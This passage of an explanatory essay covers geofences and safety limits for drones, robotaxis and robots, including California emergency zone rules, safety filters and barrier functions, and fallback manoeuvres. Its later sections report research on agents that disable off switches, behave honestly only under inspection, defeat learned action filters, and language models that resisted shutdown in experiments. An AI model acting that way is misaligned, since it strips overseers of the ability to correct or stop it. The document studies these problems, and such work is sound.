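Cutting power changes the trigger distance, because a falling drone keeps moving forwards. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². Ignoring air resistance and wind, a drone travelling at 15 metres a second and 50 metres up moves about 48 metres forwards as it falls, compared with 22.5 metres for braking in the earlier example. With the same delay and position error, the unit would have to cut power about 66 metres from the boundary. It is also only suitable where the drone has a safe enough place to fall.

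The European Union requires much less. Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires "geo-awareness" on drones in classes C1, C2 and C3, which cover many of the drones sold for ordinary use. The drone must be able to load and update data on restricted zones. It must also warn the remote pilot of a potential breach, or when its positioning is too poor for the function to work, but the pilot has to act on the warning.

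Geo-awareness therefore counts as advice on the scale of enforcement strength, and a pilot who wants to film over an airfield can ignore the warning. The regulation allows manufacturers to add a function that keeps the drone out of a zone, as DJI did for years with its own geofence, but doesn't require one. The argument for leaving the decision with the pilot is that an automatic stop can be dangerous, for example when the drone is avoiding a helicopter. That discretion helps careful pilots avoid accidents, but it also lets determined ones enter the zone.

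### Zones issued within minutes

Some boundaries can't be drawn before the journey starts. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reported that on June 20, 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke. Zoox recalled all its vehicles the next month. The car's sensors had not kept it out, but the firefighters knew exactly where the fire was.

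California's April 2026 rules let such officials pass the information on through emergency messages. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). A message goes through several steps between the official and the car.

An official who wants to start sending messages first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to provide whatever information the official needs. A city that gives notice on the day of an emergency could wait six weeks for it.

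Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send a geofencing message. It must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and officials can extend this later. The underlying statute, published by FindLaw, lets them identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other commonly used method.

**Drawing the zone.** A geofence needs a polygon, but an address gives only a point. If a dispatcher sends only an intersection, the company or its software has to decide how many metres around it to close. The statute sets no radius. A company losing fares on a busy night has a reason to draw a small zone, so an official who cares about the zone's shape would do better to send coordinates for its corners.

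**Directing the fleet.** Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

Each car then has to receive the direction and change its route. Cars inside the zone have to find a way out, possibly through the traffic, hoses and parked fire engines that led the official to close it.

The two minutes cover only the company's part. Before that, an official has to recognise the danger and write the message, and afterwards the car needs time to get out. At 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres a second, a car can cover about 1.3 km in two minutes, so one that is a few streets away can enter the zone before the company has broken any rule. In the trigger-distance formula, t has gone from a fraction of a second to 120 seconds, which makes the v·t term so large that braking distance hardly matters.

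The rule is weaker than its announcement. California DMV announced that no automated vehicle may enter a closed zone and any already inside must exit. But the legal definition in the department's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an area "from which a manufacturer must issue direction to its fleet". According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it changed the definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further. A company can therefore meet the two-minute deadline while one of its cars is still parked across the fire station's exit, because there is no separate deadline for the zone to be empty.

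The department still has some leverage, because it can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a zone. A company must also certify that it meets the two-minute duty when it applies to expand its permit, so a company that wants more territory has a commercial reason to build the system. As with the freeway ban on Waymo, the order affects the cars only if the company acts on it.

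A false message could also close a street. The statute doesn't specify how to check that a message comes from a real official, and it allows "commonly available communication methods". The state does require companies to certify that their vehicles meet appropriate industry standards for defending against intrusions and false control commands. The company has 120 seconds, which limits how carefully it can check each sender.

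A geofence can only direct away a car that is able to move, so officials have other ways to deal with one that stays in the zone. The company must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and its remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed, or let an official move it. If the car has an override inside, police and firefighters must have access to it.

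Without such rules, this can go slowly, as it did in San Francisco during a power cut on December 20, 2025. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) reported that dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes.

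### What has happened since July 2026

The new power's first big test could have been the Fourth of July, three days after it took effect. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and that some ran out of charge and needed towing. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state that cars had got stuck in travel lanes and that public shuttles were trapped in the gridlock, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Lurie also wrote that the cars were struggling before the fireworks began. A zone sent at that point might have kept more cars from arriving. By the end of the show, cars told to leave would have had no clear road out.

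It is not publicly clear how often officials have sent emergency messages since July. The best-documented zone was planned for Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show, in October. The city restricted Waymo and Zoox across much of the Marina District and the Embarcadero and all of the Presidio. A city transport official quoted in KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* attributed the decision to "lessons learned" from July. The city had used geofences for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival, but not for previous Fleet Weeks.

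Fleet Week had been on the calendar for months, so it doesn't fit the statute's definition of an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence. The mayor also has little authority to set standards for automated cars. The zone may therefore have depended on the companies' cooperation. They had good reason to cooperate after July, but could refuse at a later event if it meant losing too many rides.

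There was also more than one kind of limit. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) described a ban on picking up or dropping off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near the Wharf, with much of the Embarcadero off limits. The passenger ban requires a check when the customer books, but a car might still drive through the area. Keeping cars out altogether requires the full loop.

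A federal bill would close the gap for planned events. The bill, which Representative Kevin Mullin announced on July 28, would let local officials send geofencing notices during emergencies or major events, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), the bill as announced provided no extra money for public safety agencies, which would need training to use it.

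California will also fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The fines give companies a reason to care whether the car moves, which the two-minute rule does not. But 30 minutes is a long time at a fire, and a company would not be fined under this rule if its car blocked a fire engine for 29 minutes.

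## Blocking and penalising: how a controller keeps a limit when its goal changes

Once a geofence supplies the distance to a boundary, the software can use that distance to add a penalty to its route calculation or to decide when to stop the wheels. Either method can keep a robot in its district for months, but the two behave differently when someone changes the robot's goal.

### A price for crossing

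Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer in 8 minutes by staying inside its district, or in 3 minutes by taking a shortcut outside it. Its planner adds w penalty points for each minute and a flat 6 points for crossing the boundary, then picks the route with the lower total.

| Weight on a minute, w | Inside route, 8w | Outside route, 3w + 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | Stays inside |
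| 1.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Tie |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | Crosses |

The shortcut saves five minutes, so the robot crosses whenever 5w exceeds 6. An engineer who tests the robot on this trip at w = 1 will record no crossings, no matter how many times the robot repeats it. If the company then doubles w, the robot will cross every time.

The engineer could instead set the penalty equal to six minutes of travel, so that it grows with w. The comparison becomes 8w against 9w, so changing w no longer affects the choice of route. But the limit still fails on a trip where the shortcut saves seven minutes, and it may fail if the company adds a bonus for orders delivered within the hour.

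Researchers often state such limits as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The constrained version also adds up costs and sets a ceiling on their total. The aim is to find the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward J(π) while keeping the cost J_C(π) at or below the ceiling.

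That is formally a hard limit, but a common solution method turns it back into a penalty. The software maximises J − λJ_C, where the Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of cost. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the training process adjusts λ based on the policy's measured cost.

If the delivery robot is allowed no crossings, λ has to exceed 5w on this trip. A λ of 6, tuned at w = 1, is too low at w = 2, where it has to exceed 10. If the company freezes λ after training, the limit fails as before. If the software keeps adjusting λ, it rises only after the robot breaks the limit. If λ started at 6 and rose by 0.75 with each crossing, the robot would cross six times before λ reached 10.5, which is high enough to keep the robot inside.

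Penalties are hard to tune even when the reward stays the same. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that a small penalty leads to serious violations, while a large one tends to cause rapid oscillations and frequent violations. Multipliers can overshoot too, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that results depended heavily on how fast the multiplier could change. Still, a range of penalties can work. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared five penalties in a grid world and found that 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 had little more effect than zero.

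A much larger penalty works fairly well for a planner that compares routes with known outcomes. If the penalty were 1,000 points, w would have to pass 200 before the planner chose the shortcut. A large penalty works less well when outcomes are uncertain. If a slipping wheel gives the robot a 1% chance of drifting over the line on a pavement near the edge, the planner adds 10 points to any route along that pavement. At w = 1, the whole 8-minute trip adds only 8 points, so the robot may avoid customers it has permission to serve.

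Large penalties can also hinder learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated robot to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. With large penalties for unsafe moves, the robot never reached the top score. It reached that score either with ordinary penalties or with a filter that corrected unsafe moves.

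### Checking each action

A safety filter checks the action the planner chooses, without changing the planner's scores. An early design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while there is still time to recover. Engineers then don't have to verify the complex controller, which may be a large neural network.

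*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter with the same structure. The filter lets the task's actions through until a critic, a network trained to predict violations, predicts one, and then it switches to a fallback action.

A shield is a filter that software computes in advance from a written rule. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "next", and add a rough model of how the environment can respond. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes any move the model allows and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm finds all the states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to those states.

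Their water tank shows why a shield has to plan ahead. The tank must stay below 100 litres, and a valve lets in up to 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The learning agent's task is to save heating energy, and the shield contains no information about heating.

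A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of permitted actions, or sit after the agent and replace any unsafe choice. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface without changing the agent's performance. The shields for the grid-world, driving and tank experiments each took two seconds or less to compute.

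### A barrier for the delivery robot

Shields of this kind work with lists of states and actions, but a robot's speed and position vary continuously. Control barrier functions deal with that case. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe safety with a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller must choose actions so that

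rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as h gets smaller, and reaches zero at the edge.

For a robot heading straight for a line at distance d, with speed v and maximum braking a, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left if the robot braked fully from now on. As it approaches, d falls at rate v while v changes at rate u, the robot's acceleration. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − vu/a. With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

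u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

Take d = 2 m, v = 1.5 m/s, a = 1.5 m/s² and k = 1 per second. Full braking would use 0.75 metres, so h is 1.25 metres, and the limit on u is 1.5 × (1.25/1.5 − 1) = −0.25 m/s². The robot must brake at 0.25 m/s² or more. At the same speed but other distances, the filter gives these limits:

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.25 m | +1.75 m/s² |
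| 2 m | 1.25 m | −0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.25 m | −1.25 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0 m | −1.5 m/s², full braking |

The constant k sets how late the filter intervenes. With k = 2, a robot 2 metres from the line could still accelerate at 1 m/s².

At each moment, Ames and colleagues' filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In this example, that is the lower of the proposed acceleration and the highest permitted acceleration, with braking counted as negative. If the planner proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s² from 2 metres away, the filter substitutes braking at 0.25 m/s². If the planner proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter leaves that unchanged.

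### Why the guarantee does not depend on the goal

The inequality contains the robot's distance, speed and braking, and the constant k, so it stays the same when w, the customer's address or the company's bonus scheme changes. Ames and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about the controller's purpose, that any controller keeps the robot in the safe set if it meets this condition and its output varies smoothly enough with the state.

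Let x be the machine's state, u the proposed action and K(x) the set of permitted actions. The filter F satisfies F(x, u) ∈ K(x) for every u. K depends only on x, so a change of motivation changes u but not the set of permitted actions in a given state. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly note that a shield depends on its rule, its model of the surroundings and the inputs and outputs it monitors, regardless of the learning algorithm.

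At w = 2, the planner still sends the delivery robot towards the shortcut, and the filter stops it at the line. The robot stays within its limit but doesn't make the delivery. If the planner has no information about the filter, it may keep choosing the shortcut and never try the 8-minute route. The filter guarantees safety, which here means that the robot never crosses the line, but not what computer scientists call liveness, which here means that it eventually makes the delivery.

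The two kinds of requirement can share one calculation as long as only one of them can be relaxed. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. In cruise control, the software is penalised for missing the driver's chosen speed, but the gap to the car ahead is a barrier it must respect however large that penalty becomes.

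*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) addresses the stalling problem by training a robot's task policy with the filter in place. Because the filter corrects the policy's actions during training, the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This training would encourage a delivery robot to learn the longer route.

Training behind a filter also makes the agent dependent on it. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' training schemes, the agent credits its rejected action with the reward earned by the safe replacement, so it may never learn to stop proposing unsafe actions. Punishing the agent for such proposals does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. A year without violations may therefore be due to the filter, and violations could occur if a company removes it.

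The guarantee also depends partly on the goal if the filter tolerates some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a grid world with lava, using risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which set how far the agent had to stay from the lava. If 1,000 decisions each carried an independent risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one accident would be about 63%. An agent with no reason to go near the lava would run much less risk under the same shield. In a second environment, where an adversary tried to catch the agent, the researchers set the threshold to zero and computed the shield for the adversary's worst possible behaviour.

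### Four conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the filter or its measurements, the motion model is accurate, a safe action always exists, and the limit covers the harm it is meant to prevent.

An agent can interfere with a filter even if the filter's code is protected. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. The delivery robot's barrier has no neural network to fool, but it relies on measurements of d and v. If the same learning process also adjusts the calibration of the wheel sensors, a reward for fast delivery could favour a calibration that reads too low. NASA's Safeguard avoids part of this problem by running separately from the autopilot. The robot's owners can still change k, move the line or unplug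 the unit.

Ordinary conditions such as rain can make the model of motion wrong. If wet pavement cuts the robot's real braking from 1.5 m/s² to 1.0 m/s², the filter still treats travelling at 1.5 m/s, 0.75 metres from the line, as safe, because h is zero there. But the robot now needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it ends up about 38 centimetres outside. The proof no longer applies, although a low k gives some protection because the robot slows down earlier.

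The worked case also left out delay and position error. With a delay of half a second and an error of 10 centimetres, the filter should treat a distance of 2 metres as 1.15 metres. The required braking then rises from 0.25 to 1.1 m/s².

Ames and colleagues point out that noise and modelling errors can push a machine out of its safe set, and that a controller meeting their condition will bring it back. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extend the theory to disturbed models of motion. Being steered back helps a car that has drifted towards the edge of its lane, but a robot that can only brake will stop beyond the line and stay there. Shields guarantee nothing if the surroundings depart from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm counts the game as won in that case, because the shield only has to work where the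 model is right.

The barrier in the worked case always leaves a safe action because, as long as h is zero or more, it never requires more braking than the robot can deliver. Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing such barriers. The designer chooses a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and sets h to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the machine began the manoeuvre now. For full braking towards a line, h is d − v²/(2a).

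However, the calculation has to start inside the safe set. If officials close a street while a robotaxi is in it, h is already negative, and the car needs a way out instead of a filter that stops it at the edge. Limits can also conflict. If a district boundary runs down the middle of a road, a robot halfway across can stay in its district only by stopping in traffic. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter searches for a certified action for a fixed number of steps, and if it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. That may well be the best option available, but it is weaker than a proof that a safe action exists.

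The last condition is the hardest to check. A filter on the district boundary won't stop a robot from blocking a wheelchair user or driving too fast past a school inside the district. Doubling w makes both more likely, because both save time and the filter permits them. The designers may have left speed out of the filter because the robot never drove fast at w = 1. Adding it later can take a lot of work if the filter is learned. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing what counts as unsafe usually means redesigning or retraining such a filter, and proposes filters that take the safety requirement in words.

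### Reusing one filter across tasks

If a filter's limit is independent of the goal, engineers should be able to reuse the filter when the task changes. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested this with five tasks on five robot arms, using a learned filter. The filter lowered the rate of safety failures in 21 of the 25 combinations when its training had included the arm in question. When its training had left that arm out, it still helped in 19 of 25. The average failure rates over the five tasks were:

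| Robot arm | No filter | Filter trained with this arm | Filter trained without this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |

On unfamiliar arms, the filter intervened in only 9.2% of control steps and reduced the measured force from 179.6 to 102.9 newtons. This is useful and shows that some of what the filter learned carries over, but it falls far short of the guarantee for the delivery robot. Even the best result leaves a failure rate above 13%, and the filter trained without the Piper arm made that arm less safe on average.

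A separate filter can also save training time. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* describes a robot hand that turns objects without dropping them. Raising the penalty for a drop would mean retraining the task policy, which takes 28 to 30 hours for most objects and 42 for a wineglass. Training a filter on top of the finished policy takes about four hours. But that filter was trained with one fixed policy, and a new policy might produce actions that the filter has never had to correct.

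### Goals learned by accident

In the delivery example, a person changed w and could have checked the consequences. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that nobody chose. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the difference. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 of 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs right scores 99.9% on average, so a training process that stops slightly short of perfect may settle on it. Regret, by contrast, is the gap between the agent's score in a level and the highest score possible there. In the one level where the coin is elsewhere, this agent scores nothing, so its regret is as large as possible.

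Training that minimises the worst expected regret therefore rules the runner out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly varied levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They also need a training process that can generate the odd level.

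A barrier with a fixed formula is useful here because it works without anyone knowing what the agent has learned. If the delivery robot has learned to follow pavements instead of staying in its district, the filter still stops it at the district boundary. A learned filter offers less protection because its critic can misgeneralise too. For example, if every boundary in its training ran along a kerb, the critic may have learned to detect kerbs instead of boundaries.

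### Agents that learn about the stop button

A person with a stop button also acts as a filter. But an agent that keeps learning may change its behaviour because of the interruptions, even if nobody intended them to train it.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its off button would raise that average back to 1.

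Their remedy is to make the agent learn as if no interruption will ever happen again. Some algorithms already do this. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, each moves its estimate towards a target, where γ discounts later rewards:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
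- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

If a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action's low value in its estimate, which makes the situation look worse. Q-learning avoids this by using the value of the best available action, whatever the person did. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Their proofs require that interruptions sometimes fail early on, so that the agent can still explore, and that their chance of success rises towards certainty. They left open whether the same can be done for algorithms that search directly for a good policy.

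Langlois and Everitt tested one such algorithm. Their agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, and could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in its reward. In the real task, honest work earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. When the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the attempt and the agent received a reward of −3. The table compares what each algorithm learned with its behaviour in a separate off-switch test.

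| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to exploit the real task, and the supervisor stops it | No |
| Sarsa using its own intended next action | Same as Q-learning | No |
| Sarsa using the action actually taken | Avoids the real task and exploits the simulation | Yes |
| Evolution strategies, a direct policy search | Works honestly in simulation, then exploits the real task | Yes |

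The policy search earned the most reward by behaving well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But in another test, the two algorithms that left the off switch alone also "drank" whisky that made their later actions random, because they ignored this change to their actions just as they ignored interventions. A robot trained this way might fail to allow for damaged steering.

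This complicates the case for training a policy with its filter in place. An agent that learns to take the filter into account may find the legal route to the customer, or it may find a way around the filter. This training is therefore safest when the agent cannot alter the filter or its measurements.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept the switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues try to give the robot a positive reason to keep its off switch by making it uncertain about its goal. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. The robot's payoff is U, the action's value to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

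Suppose the action's value, U, is equally likely to be +4 or −2. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 2 on average, because they allow the good action and stop the bad one. More generally, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

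But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability q, waiting has an expected value of 2 − 3q, so bypassing the person is better once q exceeds one third. If the robot is certain that U is +4, bypassing is better whenever there is any chance of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the passenger a big red off switch.

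A change of motivation could therefore remove the incentive directly. If a dispatcher gives the robot a new goal as a certainty, the robot also loses its reason to wait for correction. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), however, a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the machine has private information. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

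| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking, even though its goal is to serve the person's interests. In some cases, giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less.

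*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent learning human preferences will shut down when it should, but only under certain assumptions, including that the person never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows whatever the person observes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another gap, also recognised by the original researchers, which is that an agent able to learn about its goal from another source may prefer to disable the switch and gather that information before deciding.

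Researchers also disagree about how general resistance to shutdown is. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that staying switched on helps with many individual goals, but objects that an agent may have several goals, and that others, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 language models solved maths problems until a notice said that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

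An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that unclear requests explain much of the result, which seems right for these models. But a 2% failure rate would still be poor for an operational boundary that a machine reaches hundreds of times a day.

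Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects to making shutdown depend on the robot's model of what people value. If programmers make a mistake in that model, the robot can lose its incentive to obey, and that mistake may be the reason someone is trying to shut it down. Carey argues for considering systems that obey as long as one small, verified module works correctly, though the simple ways of adding such a module to a system that learns values have their own problems.

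## What the machine does at the edge: stops, handovers and disengagements

A filter or a geofence can stop a machine at its boundary, but a poor fallback can be as dangerous as crossing it. For example, a car that has stopped in a traffic lane can cause a crash even if it is well inside its boundary.

### The fallback sequence

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's April 2026 rules, follows the SAE definitions, under which a fallback starts when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the car exits its ODD. The car's self-checks have to detect the failure, and ODD monitoring has to detect the exit.

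A level 3 car then asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. In studies summarised by DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, people needed between 2.8 and about 40 seconds to do so, depending on what they were doing, how the car warned them and what the researchers counted as a safe takeover. At 60 km/h, a car covers 47 metres in the shorter time and 667 metres in the longer. The car can give 40 seconds' notice of a boundary on its map, but probably not of a bank of fog. DEKRA adds that most takeovers in real traffic apparently come without warning, although most of the research is on takeovers with one.

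A level 4 car instead carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a minimal risk condition. Because the system is sometimes too badly damaged to do this, California requires applicants for driverless testing permits to describe a "failure mitigation strategy" that would still bring the car to a controlled stop. SAE J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of such a strategy and distinguishes it from reaching a minimal risk condition.

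Reaching the edge of the ODD is only one reason for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30, including a power failure, a lost radio connection, flash ice, other drivers breaking traffic rules and a passenger interfering with the controls. A bystander could not tell the reason from the stopped car alone.

The sequence ends when the car leaves its stopped position, the step that regulators have specified least. EU law lets a fully automated vehicle leave only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin found that neither the regulations nor the mandatory safety standards set out what should happen if the cause remains. They also point out that "minimal" means only the lowest risk available at the time, which can still be unacceptable.

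### Stopping, pulling over, turning back or asking

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Working brakes | Another vehicle hits the car, or the car blocks the road |
| Pull over | Steering, sensors and a free space | The car collides on the way, or there is no space |
| Turn back | A legal route into permitted conditions | The conditions behind the car have changed too |
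| Ask a remote assistant | A radio connection, a free assistant and a car that can still drive | The connection drops, or the assistant is busy |

Stopping in lane needs the least equipment, but how hard the car brakes matters. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind, at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 5.4 metres is enough. But the gentler stop takes 32 metres instead of 12, which could be too far if there are road workers ahead. A car that brakes in a straight line without checking its surroundings can't adjust its braking to the traffic behind and the road ahead. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* follows earlier simulations of an urban road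 by some of the same researchers, which showed that this kind of fallback could be unsafe.

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, especially on a motorway, where the surrounding traffic is fast. Kröger and Brettin consider how a remote operator should handle a car that has broken down in a motorway lane. The operator could try to drive it slowly to the hard shoulder, but the connection might drop halfway, or the fault might make the car swerve into a faster lane. On an urban road the speed difference is smaller, so there is less to gain from taking that risk. Their ranking of the options is illustrative and isn't based on measured crash rates.

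Turning back works well when the boundary is a place. A delivery robot at the edge of its district can turn round because it has just come from permitted ground. Turning back may not help a car that meets heavy rain, because it may be raining behind the car too, and on a motorway the car can't turn round at all.

A car that asks for help can get it from a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while it continues to drive itself, or from a remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Under California's definition, a remote assistant can also give the car revised goals or tasks. So a person may change the car's current objective just when the car has reached its limit, as a normal part of the service.

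That person may even take the car outside its ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails while the car is among the road workers, the operator can no longer control it, and the car is somewhere its driving system wasn't designed to work. J3016 doesn't directly address this case.

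Their remedy is to give remote operation its own ODD. The operator may take the car only where a dedicated onboard system could bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. The safety argument then depends on that system instead of the mobile network, whose reliability is almost impossible to guarantee. This seems the right approach, though it makes remote help less useful, because the places where a car most needs help are often where stopping safely is difficult.

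Remote operators may have to understand an unfamiliar scene within moments, after a long spell with nothing to do, using data from the car that has just failed. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, but expect fewer as operators gain experience. In Germany and Switzerland, the operator checks manoeuvres that the car proposes and accepts one. If the car can't move itself, Swiss law allows only a driver at the scene to move it.

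### A robot on the railway tracks

On the evening of January 15, 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a level crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. A witness, Guillermo Dapelo, said the robot had been stuck for roughly 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). He also said that a nearby Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's location, and that the train came within minutes. No injuries were reported.

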